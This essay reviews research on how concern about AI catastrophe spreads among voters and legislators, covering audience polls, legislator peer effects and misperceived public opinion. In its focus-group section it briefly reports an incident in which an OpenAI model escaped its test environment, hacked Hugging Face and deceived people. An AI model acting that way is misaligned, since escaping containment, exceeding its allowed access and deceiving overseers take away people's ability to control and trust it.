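The average is a better guide than the median to how much the audience changed its mind, and it rose only from 50.5 to 56.9 percent. People chose from seven ranges, such as 40 to 60 percent or 60 to 80 percent, and the researchers counted each answer as the midpoint of its range. Of the 89 people who answered both times, 54 chose the same range, 29 chose a higher one and 6 a lower one. The median is the 45th of those 89 answers when they are put in order. If 44 people choose 60 percent or more, the median is 50, and if one more person does, it jumps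 to 70.

Newcomers changed their estimates the most. Among the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, 9 raised their estimates and none lowered them, for an average increase of 12 points. Estimates among the 32 who had heard a great deal changed by only 3 points. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimates, and two lowered them. This pattern would be expected if people were learning from the arguments, since newcomers had the most to learn. But Deutsch and Gerard found that people who are unsure of their own judgment are also the most open to influence from others, which might also explain why newcomers changed more.

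Audience members had several hundred chances to influence one another during the hour, since they could hear laughter and silence, see their neighbors' faces and listen to other people's worried questions. Anonymous answers reduce the pressure to fit in, as Kestin and Soares point out, but they don't stop someone from taking a neighbor's alarm as evidence.

The audience was also unusual. These people had chosen to hear about a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and their median estimate beforehand was 50 percent, ten times the 5 percent that AI researchers gave in a 2023 survey. About 180 people attended, so roughly half didn't answer both times. There was no comparison group, and the speaker and the moderator wrote up the results. The organizers recorded the event, so other researchers could randomly assign people to watch the recording alone or in a full hall. If both groups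 changed by the same amount, the arguments probably caused the change, rather than the crowd.

A survey of 111 AI experts, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), found that those least familiar with AI safety were also the least concerned about catastrophe. The arguments may convince most people who study them. But people who are already worried have more reason to study them, and at Harvard, how much people had heard about the subject was not significantly related to how high they put the risk beforehand.

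### Emails to state legislators

Email is a useful way to study how legislators respond to information itself, because a legislator who opens an email alone can't see how her colleagues react to it. For *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting* (2023), Schiff and Schiff worked with an AI think tank in late 2021 to email more than 7,300 state legislative offices in the United States. They randomly varied whether the email told a story, provided expert information with a fact sheet, or only gave background on the think tank. One of the stories was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of a facial recognition error. They also varied whether the email emphasized competition or ethics. Every email invited the recipient to a webinar on AI.

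The researchers counted how many offices clicked on a link, registered for the webinar or attended it. Expert information increased this engagement by 28 percent compared with the background email, and stories increased it by 34 percent. The difference between expert information and stories could be due to chance. These are relative increases, so if 100 in every 1,000 offices had responded to the background email, 128 would have responded to expert information and 134 to a story.

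Schiff and Schiff add in their summary of the experiment that ethical arguments were as engaging as economic ones, regardless of party. Offices in states that hadn't yet passed AI laws responded more, much as newcomers at Harvard changed their estimates more.

The experiment shows that legislators' offices will look into AI without any sign that colleagues are interested. It can't show whether anyone's beliefs changed, because a click is a sign of curiosity and may have come from an aide. None of the emails mentioned extinction. The researchers also didn't test whether interest from colleagues would have had a larger effect than a story, which they could have done by telling a random half of the offices how many other legislators had already registered.

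### Incidents and experience

In the summer of 2026, the political research company Engagious ran two rounds of focus groups that happened to compare a warning with an incident. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes how conservative and liberal men and women reacted to a script as they listened. The July script argued that people should worry about catastrophic risks because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, had warned about them. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

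In August, the researchers replaced the three executives with the incident that Alex Sobel cited when he argued for a ban. An OpenAI model had escaped its test environment, hacked the company Hugging Face and, by Engagious' account, engaged in deception. Most participants hadn't heard of the incident, and many were horrified. Engagious reports that the story had "a sizable persuasive effect" and that catastrophic risks no longer seemed implausible to people.

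If that is right, an event can persuade people who reject a warning because of who gives it. But Engagious had also changed other parts of the script, for instance by admitting that the risks sounded like science fiction, which may have made listeners less suspicious. The report gives no sample size, and there was no control group. Focus group participants also hear each other, so one horrified person may have influenced the rest.

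Using AI could also change people's minds, because it gives them evidence that no politician or journalist has selected. *Trust, experience, and innovation* (Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen, 2025) found that experience with a chatbot such as ChatGPT was one of the main factors associated with Americans' concerns about AI. But people who are less worried may be more willing to try a chatbot, so this doesn't show that using one changes how worried people are. Somebody who uses a chatbot to write emails also learns little about whether a more capable system could escape human control, and nearly everyone depends on other people for information about that.

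### Trusting an expert and following a group

The main difficulty for the view that people respond to arguments and events, not to one another, is that most people will never test an AI model for deception, so what they call the evidence is usually an account by someone who did. A person who says she ignores her friends and listens to scientists is still relying on other people. In Deutsch and Gerard's terms, believing an expert is informational influence, just as copying the students in the smoky room would be.

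She may be relying on them in a much better way than by following a group, though. Learning from an expert means changing a belief because the expert probably has evidence she lacks, rather than because the people around her, who may know nothing about the subject, have reacted.

Suppose a voter thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a new AI system is dangerous, and a professional tester then warns that it is. The tester would have an 80 percent chance of giving this warning if the system were dangerous and a 20 percent chance if it were not, so the warning is four times as likely if the danger is real. The voter's odds should rise from 1:9 to 4:9, which is a probability of about 31 percent.

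Three of her friends then tell her they are worried too. If they are only repeating the tester's warning, she has learned nothing new about the system and should stay at 31 percent. If she treats each friend as another independent tester, she will quadruple her odds three more times and end up at 97 percent.

Researchers could distinguish learning from following by varying what they tell people about where an opinion came from, as in the proposed experiment with bored companions. Someone who is learning should also change her mind less when she finds out that ten worried people all read the same article. Researchers could also give people the tester's full results. The tester's opinion should then matter less to those who are learning, because they can judge the evidence themselves.

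Existing experiments don't go this far, but some vary the messenger. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, gave 2,142 Americans positive or negative messages about AI's effect on the environment. The content changed people's opinions, but whether the message came from a scientist or a journalist made little difference. This suggests people weighed the message and didn't simply defer to a scientist. A message from their own party's leader might have produced a different result.

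Agreement among scientists can also be persuasive by itself. Two experiments in *How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI* (2026) found that telling people about a scientific consensus increased their support for AI. A consensus is strong evidence if the scientists reached it independently, but it also shows people which side most respectable people are on. The experiments can't easily distinguish the effect of the evidence from the effect of this social cue.

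Whom people accept as an expert may also depend on their group. In an October 2025 survey of 2,519 Americans, the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) found that AI was not a polarized issue, but that the parties differed in how much they trusted scientists to keep the public's interests in mind. *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists* (2025) found that political ideology predicted people's views of climate science much better than their views of AI science. If views of AI science become more politically divided, Democrats and Republicans could hear the same expert statement and learn different amounts from it, even if both were trying to be accurate.

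Research on conversation also counts against the idea that facts are mainly what change people's minds. Northwestern University's *Who is persuasive* (2025) describes a study, not about AI, in which ordinary people could change one another's opinions. Bombarding people with facts to prove them wrong was ineffective, and people who emphasized their own political knowledge did worst. An argument about AI might therefore be more persuasive coming from a friend than from a specialist, even if the friend knows much less.

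### What this view predicts

If people respond mainly to evidence, the same event should shift opinion by similar amounts among Democrats and Republicans, and in different countries. If party loyalty matters more, the parties should move apart once their leaders disagree about what the event means. Researchers can test this with the warnings of September 2026, because opinion shifted afterwards in both Britain and the United States.

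Similar shifts in both parties wouldn't be conclusive, because the leaders of both might react in the same way and bring their supporters with them. Timing can help identify the cause. If voters become more worried in the first hours after an incident, before their leaders or most of their friends have said anything, the incident is the most likely cause. If concern rises only after people they know start talking about it, and rises most among those with several worried friends, influence from other people looks like the better explanation.

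The fourth explanation also predicts that learning what peers think will have little effect on people who have already seen the evidence. To test this, researchers could show every participant the same account of an AI incident, then tell a random half what share of people in their town are worried about it. The other explanations all allow for a larger effect, although party loyalty predicts one mainly when the peers belong to the participant's own party. The study would have to be large, because small studies often miss real effects, so finding none in a small study would be weak support for the prediction. If about half of the participants would be worried anyway, the researchers would need roughly 4,400 people in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting a 3-point effect.

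## Do legislators take positions from their colleagues?

In 1969 the political scientist John Kingdon interviewed a random sample of members of the US House of Representatives about how they had decided on particular votes. He interviewed them at the time of each vote or within a few days, so that they would still remember their reasons (*Congressmen's Voting Decisions, 1969*; Kingdon, 2014). The interviews covered 15 issues and seven possible influences, including constituents, fellow members, party leaders and staff. The resulting book, *Congressmen's Voting Decisions*, describes members weighing cues from colleagues along with their constituents' expectations and their own views. Party leaders and senior committee members mattered less than most people assumed, according to Haston (1974), in *Book Reviews*.

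Another set of interviews, published by Donald Matthews and James Stimson in 1975, suggests why legislators turn to colleagues. *Expertise, Networks, and Interpersonal Influence in Congress* (Fong 2020) draws on their work to list the options of a member who must vote on something she doesn't understand. She can study it, but she has little time. She can skip the vote, but voters may punish her if she does that often. She can vote with most of her party, or she can find out how a colleague who knows the subject and shares her general outlook is voting. The last option is quick and works even when the party is split.

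Interviews can't show how often legislators take positions from their colleagues. The members Kingdon interviewed may have exaggerated how much they relied on colleagues, or not noticed it. Lowe and Jo surveyed current and former members of Iceland's parliament, and most doubted that members influence one another at all. But a seating lottery in that parliament suggests that they do, slightly. Researchers have therefore looked for cases where chance determines which legislators learn something or whom they sit beside. The studies below concern ordinary legislation, not frontier AI risk.

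### Briefing some members and watching the others

The political scientist Adam Zelizer worked for a caucus, a group of legislators with a shared interest, in an unnamed Southern state legislature. In an interview for Niskanen Center's *Policymakers follow informed expertise*, he describes meeting with about 75 legislators. Each received information about randomly chosen bills, so he could compare the positions legislators took with and without it, and check whether a briefing affected colleagues who hadn't received it. After two such experiments, Zelizer (2019) concluded in *When one state legislator changes their position expect others to follow* that changing one person's mind can lead others to follow.

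The second experiment compared briefings by staff with briefings by an interest-group advocate. *Supplementary Materials for "Is Position-Taking Contagious?"* (Zelizer, 2018) gives the effects in percentage points for everyone chosen for a briefing, whether or not they attended. The figures in brackets are rough 95 percent ranges.

| Who gave the briefing | Effect on the legislator chosen for it | Effect on colleagues |
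|---|---|---|
| Staff | 4.4 (−2.9 to 11.7) | 6.4 (0.5 to 12.3) |
| Advocate | 0.7 (−6.4 to 7.8) | 4.4 (−1.5 to 10.3) |

These estimates adjust for the fact that some bills are more popular than others and some legislators support more bills. Without the adjustment, the effects of a staff briefing are 16.7 points on the legislator and 18.0 on colleagues. The adjustment lowers the estimates a lot, which is a reason to treat the exact numbers with caution. Only the effect of staff briefings on colleagues has a range that excludes zero, and it does so narrowly. The estimates suggest that a briefing affects people who missed it more than people who heard it, which would be odd, but the ranges are wide enough that the direct effect could easily be larger.

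An earlier result of this kind rested on a coding error. Researchers had sent New Mexico legislators polling from their own districts about a bill. Coppock (2014), in *Information Spillovers*, reanalyzed the votes and found that the information seemed to have also reached like-minded colleagues, which made the total effect of the polling nearly twice as large as the original researchers had thought. Three researchers who tried to replicate the work discovered that his code mistakenly treated every legislator as equally close to every other in ideology.

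Coppock withdrew the conclusion in the correction. The new best estimate was that indirect exposure reduced support for the bill by 15 points, with a range from a 32.5-point reduction to a 20-point increase. New Mexico's legislators may have passed the information on, but the experiment was too small to detect it.

### Who sits next to whom

Members of the California Assembly sit in pairs at adjoining desks. Masket (2008), in *Where You Sit is Where You Stand*, compared deskmates with other pairs of members over three decades of recorded votes and found that deskmates voted identically on a sizeable subset of those votes. This may again reflect homophily, because members who already agreed could have arranged to sit together.

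Most of the larger party groups in the European Parliament seat ordinary members in alphabetical order, so a member called Joly sits beside one called Jadot whether or not they get along. *Peer Effects in Legislative Voting* (Harmon, Fisman and Kamenica, 2018) used this rule to study votes on 5,297 proposals between 2006 and 2010. Two members of the same group voted differently 8.55 percent of the time. Sitting side by side reduced this by 0.6 percentage points, so over a thousand votes a pair of neighbors would disagree about 80 times instead of 86. Coming from the same country had a far larger effect, of about 5 points.

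People with similar surnames might also have similar backgrounds, so the researchers adjusted for how close the names were. Party leaders don't sit alphabetically, and those with adjacent names were no more likely than others to vote alike, which suggests that the effect came from the seating rather than the names.

In the smaller groups that don't seat members alphabetically, members who sat together disagreed about 3 points less than other pairs, five times the effect of alphabetical seating. Friends may influence each other more than strangers do, which could explain some of the difference, but much of it is probably homophily. Homophily could also inflate Masket's California figures.

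The European Parliament meets in both Brussels and Strasbourg, and the rows end in different places, so some members sit next to each other in only one city. Members who had sat together at the last meeting in one city disagreed about half a point less in the other, even after Harmon and colleagues accounted for their current seats. Copying the person beside them can't fully explain this, so they had either changed their minds about something or formed an alliance.

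New members of the US House choose their offices in an order set by lottery, which partly determines who ends up near whom. *Estimating the Causal Effects of Social Interaction with Endogenous Networks* (Rogowski and Sinclair, 2012) used this lottery and found no evidence that members with nearby offices were more likely to vote alike or support each other's bills.

This is compatible with the European result, because the lottery couldn't have detected an effect so small. Rogowski and Sinclair estimate in their appendix that having offices in the same building raised a pair's rate of agreement by 4 percent in the first 150 votes of a term, with a range from about 8 percent lower to 17 percent higher. The effect in Europe was equivalent to an increase of less than 1 percent. The lottery is therefore good evidence against a huge effect, but provides almost no evidence for or against a modest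 one.

Iceland's parliament also assigns seats by lottery, and it mixes the parties. Lowe and Jo found that two members from different parties were 0.5 to 1 percentage point more likely to vote alike if the lottery had seated them next to each other. The effect was robust only for contested bills, and it was gone by the following year. Harmon and colleagues found no sign of influence between neighbors from different party groups in the European Parliament, though they couldn't rule it out.

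### Cosponsorship networks

A legislator may not trust a random neighbor's judgment. To study influence between members who do trust each other, researchers need some record of who those members are, and in Congress they often use cosponsorship. The member who introduces a bill is its sponsor, and others can add their names as cosponsors. If Ruth Keller, the invented representative, cosponsors a colleague's bill on AI testing, a researcher draws an arrow from her to the colleague. Together, these arrows form a cosponsorship network. *Connecting the Congress* (Fowler, 2006) uses this method for all 280,000 pieces of legislation proposed in the House and Senate from 1973 to 2004.

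A cosponsorship network shows whose bills attract support, which members work with the other party, and who connects groups that otherwise have little contact. It doesn't show why anyone signed. A legislator may cosponsor a colleague's bill because the colleague persuaded her, she already agreed with it, she wants a favor in return, or she faces a close election and wants to look bipartisan. A cluster of cosponsors around an AI bill therefore isn't evidence that concern about AI spread among them, even if they joined one by one.

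Fong got around this by using the network to identify existing relationships, then looking at what happened after a change in committee membership. When a member of Congress dies, resigns or switches committees mid-session, someone else takes the seat and learns a lot about the committee's subject. If colleagues take cues from people who know more than they do, those closest to the new committee member should start voting with that member more often on the committee's bills.

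Fong found 289 of these appointments between 1979 and 2015. He counted a colleague as close if they had cosponsored at least ten of the new member's bills over the previous three Congresses, or at least five if the two belonged to different parties. He then matched each pair with a similar pair in which nobody had joined the committee. Close colleagues had agreed on 73.5 percent of votes before the appointment, and the appointment raised this by 2.9 percentage points, or about four votes. Because Fong compared changes over time, a lasting similarity between two colleagues can't explain the increase.

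Fong also estimates that cues of this kind decide 18.4 percent of all votes in Congress, with a range from 5.4 to 31.5 percent. This figure is much less secure. Fong multiplied the average member's sources of cues, about 46, by the four votes that each one seemed to change. But several of a member's friends may sit on the same committee and give the same advice on the same bill, so this method may count one changed vote several times. The estimate could also be too low, because a colleague who has sat on a committee for ten years may be more influential than the newcomers Fong studied.

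### Why the results differ

The effects range from about half a point for neighbors in Europe and Iceland to about 3 points for Fong's close colleagues and 6 for Zelizer's. They aren't strictly comparable, since Zelizer measured positions on bills and the others measured how often pairs voted alike. Still, the larger effects come from the two studies in which a legislator had just learned something. Seating two members of the European Parliament together doesn't give either of them new information. If colleagues influence each other mostly by passing on what they know, changing who sits together should have little effect.

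Influence also depends on the strength of the relationship. Among European legislators who came from the same country or were both women, sitting next to each other reduced disagreement by 1.2 to 1.4 points, about twice the average effect. Members two seats apart had no detectable effect on each other. House members with offices in the same building may never speak to each other.

Party discipline limits a neighbor's influence, because when members of the same group already agree on more than 91 percent of votes, a neighbor can affect only the rest. Fong offers a similar explanation for the surprising finding that close colleagues from the other party seemed to have more influence (4.5 points) than those from the same party (1.4 points). A colleague from a member's own party usually gives the same advice as the party, so it makes no difference, while a trusted colleague from the other party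 is more likely to say something the member hasn't already heard. However, the gap could be due to chance, and pairs from different parties also had more disagreements left to resolve.

It is less clear how the stakes of a vote affect members' influence on each other. In Europe, the effect of neighbors grew to nearly 2 points on proposals decided by a margin of 1 percent or less, even though one might expect members to ignore their neighbors when a lot is at stake. Members may lobby each other harder when the result is in doubt, or the parties may be less united on such proposals. None of these researchers varied the penalty for following a colleague, which is what would matter to a legislator worried about ridicule or a hostile super PAC.

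### What carries over to AI

Cues should matter most on subjects like frontier AI risk, which is technical and which few legislators have studied. Party cues on the subject still seemed weak in the summer of 2026. Until a party takes a position, members who want to vote with it have few cues to follow other than those of colleagues who have read the reports.

If party leaders commit to a position, colleagues should influence legislators less, at least those in the same party, though they might still matter somewhat. Fong's data cover decades of growing hostility between the parties, and legislators still took cues from colleagues. A Republican who has often worked with a Democrat could still learn from that Democrat's vote on an AI bill after both parties had taken sides.

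These studies measured votes and public positions, not beliefs. The lasting effect in the European Parliament is the best sign that beliefs sometimes change too, but it could also be loyalty to a former neighbor.

A legislator who joins a technology committee, studies AI and decides that the danger is overblown should influence close colleagues just as much as one who comes away frightened. Zelizer's and Fong's results therefore support the idea that legislators follow each other, but they don't favor either of the first two explanations of belief about AI risk.

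An effect of this size also wouldn't normally set off the chain reaction that ControlAI hopes for in Westminster. Suppose each new supporter of a statement on superintelligence has five close colleagues and raises each one's chance of signing by 6 percentage points. Ten supporters would then bring in three more, who would bring in about one, and the process would stop at around 14. For it to continue, each supporter would have to recruit at least one other, which would take about 17 close colleagues at 6 points each. This assumes that every supporter adds the same amount. If people need to see three or four friends sign before considering it, as Centola and Macy argued, a small average effect could hide a much larger one in a tightly connected group.

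In Zelizer's comparison of briefers, an advocate's briefing moved the legislators who received it by an estimated 0.7 points, while a staff briefing moved its recipients by 4.4. That difference could easily be due to chance, but it is still a mild warning to campaigners, because legislators have an obvious reason to discount someone who is paid to persuade them. They may trust the same information more when it comes from a colleague.

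### A test using briefings

An organization that already plans to brief legislators about AI could also test whether colleagues follow the legislators it briefs. It can't brief everyone at once, so it could randomly choose half the offices to brief in the first six months and brief the rest in the next six. No office would miss a briefing or be deceived.

Before starting, the researchers would list each legislator's close colleagues, using cosponsorship records or a short questionnaire. After six months, they would look only at the members still waiting for a briefing, and compare those whose close colleagues had been briefed with those whose close colleagues were also waiting. News about AI would reach both groups, so it couldn't explain a difference between them.

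Well-connected members complicate the comparison. A legislator with one close colleague has a 50 percent chance that the colleague goes first, while a legislator with four has a 94 percent chance that at least one does. Well-connected members would therefore be overrepresented among legislators with a colleague who goes first, and they may differ in other ways. The researchers can address this by comparing members with the same number of close colleagues.

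The organization would also have to stick to the schedule, even when a briefed member offers to introduce a friend. Once the friend has heard the evidence directly, the researchers can no longer tell what a colleague's influence does by itself. They should count such offers as another sign of influence and postpone the meetings.

The main obstacle is sample size. If 10 percent of waiting members would support an AI bill anyway, detecting a rise of 6.4 points, Zelizer's figure for colleagues, would take about 435 waiting members in each group, which is as many members as the entire House has. Detecting a rise of 10 points would take about 200 in each group. Both numbers should be higher in practice, since friends' decisions aren't independent of each other. The American states have more than 7,000 legislators, so an organization working in many states at once could reach these numbers. It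 could also brief the same legislators about several bills, as Zelizer did, to get more than one observation per person.

The researchers should record public acts, such as cosponsoring a bill, and ask each waiting member privately how likely an AI catastrophe is. Only a rise in the private estimates would show that the concern itself had spread.

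## Do people misjudge how worried others are?

A colleague's worry about AI can influence a legislator only if she notices it. Pluralistic ignorance can keep that worry hidden, because legislators who wrongly think they are the only ones worried have little reason to speak up.

Suppose that 60 of a legislature's 100 members privately worry about losing control of AI, but that members guess, on average, that only 20 do. A worried member will say so publicly if she thinks at least 40 colleagues agree with her. Nobody speaks, and the silence seems to confirm the guess of 20. If someone surveyed the members anonymously and published the result, all 60 would be willing to speak.

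Now suppose that only 15 members are worried and the average guess is still 20. This legislature is just as quiet as the first, but publishing a survey wouldn't change anything. To show pluralistic ignorance, researchers therefore have to compare what people privately believe with what they think others believe. The questions also have to match. If members say whether they are "somewhat concerned" about AI and then guess how many colleagues fear extinction, the second figure will probably be lower even if everyone guesses correctly.

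People also tend to assume that others share their opinions, which psychologists call the false consensus effect. This can occur together with pluralistic ignorance, even though the two sound like opposites. In the first legislature, the worried members might guess 25 on average and the others 12.5. Each group's guess leans toward its own view, but both are far below the true figure of 60.

### What politicians think voters want

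Political scientists have made this comparison for issues much older than frontier AI risk. *Bias In Perceptions of Public Opinion Among Political Elites* (Broockman and Skovron, 2017) reports a 2014 survey of candidates for American state legislatures, many of whom already held office. About 1,800 responded, one in five of those invited. They estimated what percentage of people in their district would agree with various policies, and the researchers compared these estimates with a survey of 56,200 Americans that used almost the same wording.

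| Policy | Actual support in the average district | Politicians' average guess |
|---|---|---|
| Background checks for all gun sales | 84% | 48% |
| Ban on assault rifles | 57% | 39% |
| Same-sex marriage | 57% | 50% |
| Abortion always allowed as a matter of choice | 55% | 46% |
| Legal status for some undocumented immigrants | 46% | 37% |
| Police questioning of anyone they think is in the country illegally | 38% | 50% |
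| Letting employers refuse to cover birth control on religious grounds | 44% | 47% |

The politicians overestimated support for the conservative position on all seven. Their guesses rose with actual support, so they knew which districts were more liberal than others, but the guesses were too conservative nearly everywhere. Republicans accounted for much of the error, but Democrats also overestimated conservative support, so wishful thinking can't be the whole explanation.

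Broockman and Skovron suspect that politicians judged their districts by the people they heard from. In a 2008 survey, Republican citizens were 39 percent more likely than Democrats to say they had contacted their US House member's office to express an opinion. They were especially likely to contact Republican politicians, who misjudged their districts more than Democratic politicians did.

Another team of political scientists interviewed 866 members of national and regional parliaments in Belgium, Canada, Germany and Switzerland and found that 81 percent overestimated how conservative voters were. Politicians on the left did this about as much as those on the right. On immigration, however, Canadian and German politicians thought the public was more liberal than it was. In these countries, people with conservative opinions weren't generally more likely to contact a politician, so Broockman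 and Skovron's explanation may apply only to the United States.

Legislators' staff make similar mistakes. Hertel-Fernandez, Mildenberger and Stokes (2018), in *Legislative Staff and Representation in Congress*, surveyed 101 senior congressional staffers in August 2016. Ninety-one percent underestimated their constituents' support for background checks on gun sales, and 78 percent underestimated support for limits on carbon dioxide. Staffers whose member was in a close race were generally no more accurate. On repealing Barack Obama's health care law, every Democratic staffer underestimated support and nearly every Republican overestimated it, which looks like false consensus. Fewer than one in ten of the staffers invited took part, but those who did were similar to congressional staff as a whole, except that more of them were Democrats.

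Staffers who had more contact with businesses and conservative groups than with liberal and mass-membership groups made larger errors. This could be because groups seek out offices that already agree with them. But in an experiment within the survey, staffers were more likely to think a letter represented their constituents' views if it came from a business than if it came from ordinary constituents. AI companies' lobbyists might therefore influence what congressional staffers think voters want, even without changing anyone's mind about the technology.

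Later research on a broader range of influential people gives less support for a general conservative bias. In an interview for the Niskanen Center's *elites misperceive the public*, a researcher describes a large and persistent false consensus effect: elites believe the public agrees with them. If legislators do the same with AI, worried legislators will overestimate how many voters are worried, and the rest will underestimate how many are. These errors could cancel out across the legislature, although each member would still be wrong.

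All these studies treat polls as the truth. Some of the 84 percent who agreed with a statement about background checks had barely thought about it and might change their minds after a few weeks of hostile advertising. Politicians who guessed 48 percent may have been predicting how their district would vote after such a campaign. They were still wrong, because the question was how many people would agree with the statement, but the mistake may be less foolish than it looks. Voters' opinions on AI are often just as shallow, so a legislator who doubts a poll about superintelligence isn't necessarily misjudging the voters.

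### Showing politicians the polls

In the New Mexico experiment that Coppock later reanalyzed, the political scientists Daniel Butler and David Nickerson found that legislators randomly chosen to receive a letter with their district's polling on a spending bill voted more in line with their constituents. This suggests that at least some of them had misjudged their districts and wanted to know what their constituents thought. But they may instead have judged their districts correctly, and the letter may have reminded them that someone could publish the poll next to their vote.

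In *Correcting Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion Among American Elected Officials*, Kalla and Porter (2020) tried to correct politicians' errors on a larger scale by inviting 2,346 legislators, across two experiments, to view an online dashboard of their constituents' opinions. Despite a lot of outreach, only 11 percent opened it in the first experiment and 2.3 percent in the second. Those who did were no more accurate afterwards about what their constituents thought.

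So few people opened the dashboard that it is hard to tell how the information would affect a legislator who read it carefully. If the dashboard reduced the error of everyone who opened it by 10 percentage points, the average improvement among everyone invited would be 1.1 points in the first experiment and about 0.2 in the second, and most studies would miss effects that small. Still, the legislators who opened it were probably among the most curious about their constituents, so it is discouraging that even they didn't become more accurate.

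New Mexico's legislators may have used the number they received because it was about a bill they were about to vote on. A dashboard covering many issues takes more effort for a busy person to use and is less obviously useful right away. An organization that wants a legislator to know how her district feels about AI might therefore do better to send her one figure just before a vote than to give her access to a dashboard.

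Researchers can avoid the problem of legislators not looking at information by putting it in the survey itself. James Druckman and colleagues did this with 534 state legislators in *Correcting misperceptions of out-partisans decreases American legislators' support for undemocratic practices* (2023). The legislators vastly overestimated how hostile the other party's voters were and how much those voters supported undemocratic practices and political violence. They didn't make this mistake about their own party's voters. Legislators randomly chosen to see accurate figures reported less support for undemocratic practices. They also reported less hostility toward the other party, but that result was marginally significant.

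This is good evidence that what legislators think other people believe can affect their own attitudes, but the reason may not apply to AI. Someone who thinks the other side is about to break the rules has a motive to break them first, and loses that motive when she learns she was wrong. A legislator who learns that most voters fear AI has more reason to give a speech about it. She has much less reason to conclude that AI is more dangerous than she thought, unless she believes the voters know something she doesn't.

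### Climate change and the public's view of itself

Voters misjudge each other as well, and the best evidence is about climate change. In *Americans experience a false social reality by underestimating popular climate policy support* (Sparkman, Geiger and Weber, 2022), 6,119 American adults estimated what percentage of Americans were worried about climate change. The average guess was 43 percent, but the true figure was 66 percent. Average guesses of support for four major climate policies ranged from 37 to 43 percent, while actual support was 66 to 80 percent. On each question, about eight or nine in ten people guessed too low.

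Republicans' guesses were 5 to 12 points lower than Democrats', as the false consensus effect would predict, but both parties' average guesses were below 50%. People were no better at estimating opinion in their own state.

People with no idea of the answer often guess about 50 percent, which would make any popular policy seem less popular than it is. That explains only some of the error, because the average guesses were below 50 percent and many people guessed about 25 percent.

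Question wording might explain some of the rest. If a policy's description makes it sound appealing, more people will say they support it. Sparkman and colleagues used the same descriptions when asking people to guess how many others supported a policy, and argue that this would raise the guesses too. But the guesses would rise as much as stated support only if people realized how much the wording affected everyone else.

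Sparkman and colleagues also mention that people's impressions of public opinion can lag decades behind, particularly when opinion has changed recently and the law hasn't. AI seems to fit that description. Concern has grown quickly, but Congress had passed no law regulating AI by early October 2026, so someone judging by the law could easily think most people aren't worried. This is a reason to look for pluralistic ignorance about AI, but not evidence that it exists.

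The pattern extends well beyond the United States. *Large language models accurately predict public perceptions of support for climate action* (2026) reports that 69 percent of people worldwide are willing to contribute 1 percent of their income to fighting climate change and 89 percent want their government to do more. It also reviews evidence that people underestimate this support.

Correcting these beliefs sometimes changes what people do. In one experiment, the economist Peter Andre and colleagues told people how many Americans were trying to fight climate change and thought others should too. This increased donations to a climate charity, most strongly among people who doubted that climate change was a serious threat. Their own views gave them little reason to donate, so they may have been responding to what others thought.

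*What We Think Others Think and Do About Climate Change* reports less encouraging results from a later experiment. People in 11 countries underestimated how many others believe that humans are causing climate change. Telling them the true figure had little effect on what they were willing to do. At most, it made them slightly more willing to voice their opinion.

Granovetter's thresholds may be one reason a correction can fail even when people believe it. In the invented legislature, a worried member needs to think that 40 colleagues agree with her before she speaks up. If a survey raised her guess from 20 to 35, she would learn a lot but still stay quiet. Someone who already thought that most people agreed with her might also have no new reason to act after learning that the majority is larger than she thought. A correction should matter most when it moves people past their threshold for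 speaking, which probably differs from person to person.

### What people think others believe about AI

There seems to be no published poll in which voters or legislators estimate how many other people worry about an AI catastrophe. A Reuters/Ipsos poll from October 2026 covered voters' own worries and their views of the government's response. According to International Business Times' *Most U.S. Voters Want Stricter AI Rules* (2026), 57 percent of registered voters said that the Trump administration hadn't taken AI's risks seriously enough or at all, and 54 percent said the same of Congress. Eighty percent of Democrats and 61 percent of Republicans wanted stricter regulation. The Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒, in *美國選民憂 AI 威脅，近六成批川普與國會未嚴肅看待* (2026), adds that 62 percent worried that AI could escape control and endanger humanity's future, and that a third of Republicans were among the administration's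 critics.

These voters were judging what the government had done. A voter who says Congress isn't taking AI seriously enough may just have noticed that it hasn't passed a law, and she might suspect that most members are privately very worried. To show that she had misjudged them, researchers would need to know what members privately think. The poll also doesn't show what voters think other voters believe, since everyone who criticized Congress may have known that most other voters agreed.

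The existing evidence on AI leaves gaps in each direction:

| Who is guessing about whom | Evidence of actual worry | Evidence of the guess |
|---|---|---|
| Voters about other voters | Many polls | None found |
| Legislators about voters | Many polls | Staffers' guesses about voters' priorities |
| Legislators about each other | Mostly public statements and votes | A few predictions about who would sign |
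| Voters about legislators | Mostly public statements and votes | Opinions on whether Congress takes AI seriously |

British staffers and MPs wrongly told ControlAI that nobody would sign its statement. They misjudged what their colleagues would sign, but the signatures don't show how many parliamentarians were privately worried at the time. This is fairly weak evidence of pluralistic ignorance in one legislature.

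Legislators may be poor judges of how worried voters are about AI. *Politicians are better at estimating public opinion*, based on surveys in Belgium, Canada, Switzerland and Germany, found that politicians understand public opinion better on issues they think matter to voters. Few congressional staffers in Punchbowl News' survey expected AI to matter much in the midterms.

It is harder to predict whether legislators would overestimate or underestimate how worried the public is. AI regulation resembles background checks on gun sales, the policy that politicians misjudged most, because majorities of both parties' voters support it and well-funded groups oppose it. That suggests legislators would underestimate the worry. But gun owners contact politicians in large numbers, and no comparable group writes to say it isn't worried about superintelligence. In Britain, most of the people who email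 politicians about superintelligence are ControlAI subscribers, who are worried, so a politician who judged the country by those emails would overestimate the worry.

Pollsters could measure voters' guesses at little cost by adding one question to a survey. After asking people whether they worry that AI could escape human control, they could ask what percentage of Americans would say yes. If 62 percent say yes and the average guess is 40 percent, voters are underestimating how many others worry. If the average guess is 60 percent, pluralistic ignorance can't explain their silence.

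Legislators are harder to survey because they may worry about a leak even if their answers are confidential. Hertel-Fernandez and colleagues used a list experiment to ask staffers a similarly awkward question, whether they had ever changed their opinion of a bill after a group donated to their boss. About 45 percent had. For AI, researchers could give half of a group of legislators three harmless statements and ask how many they agree with, but not which ones. The other half would see the same three plus "I worry that AI could cause human extinction." Nobody would have to say whether they agreed with that statement, but if the first half agreed with 1.4 statements on average and the second half with 1.8, that would mean about 40 percent of legislators are worried.

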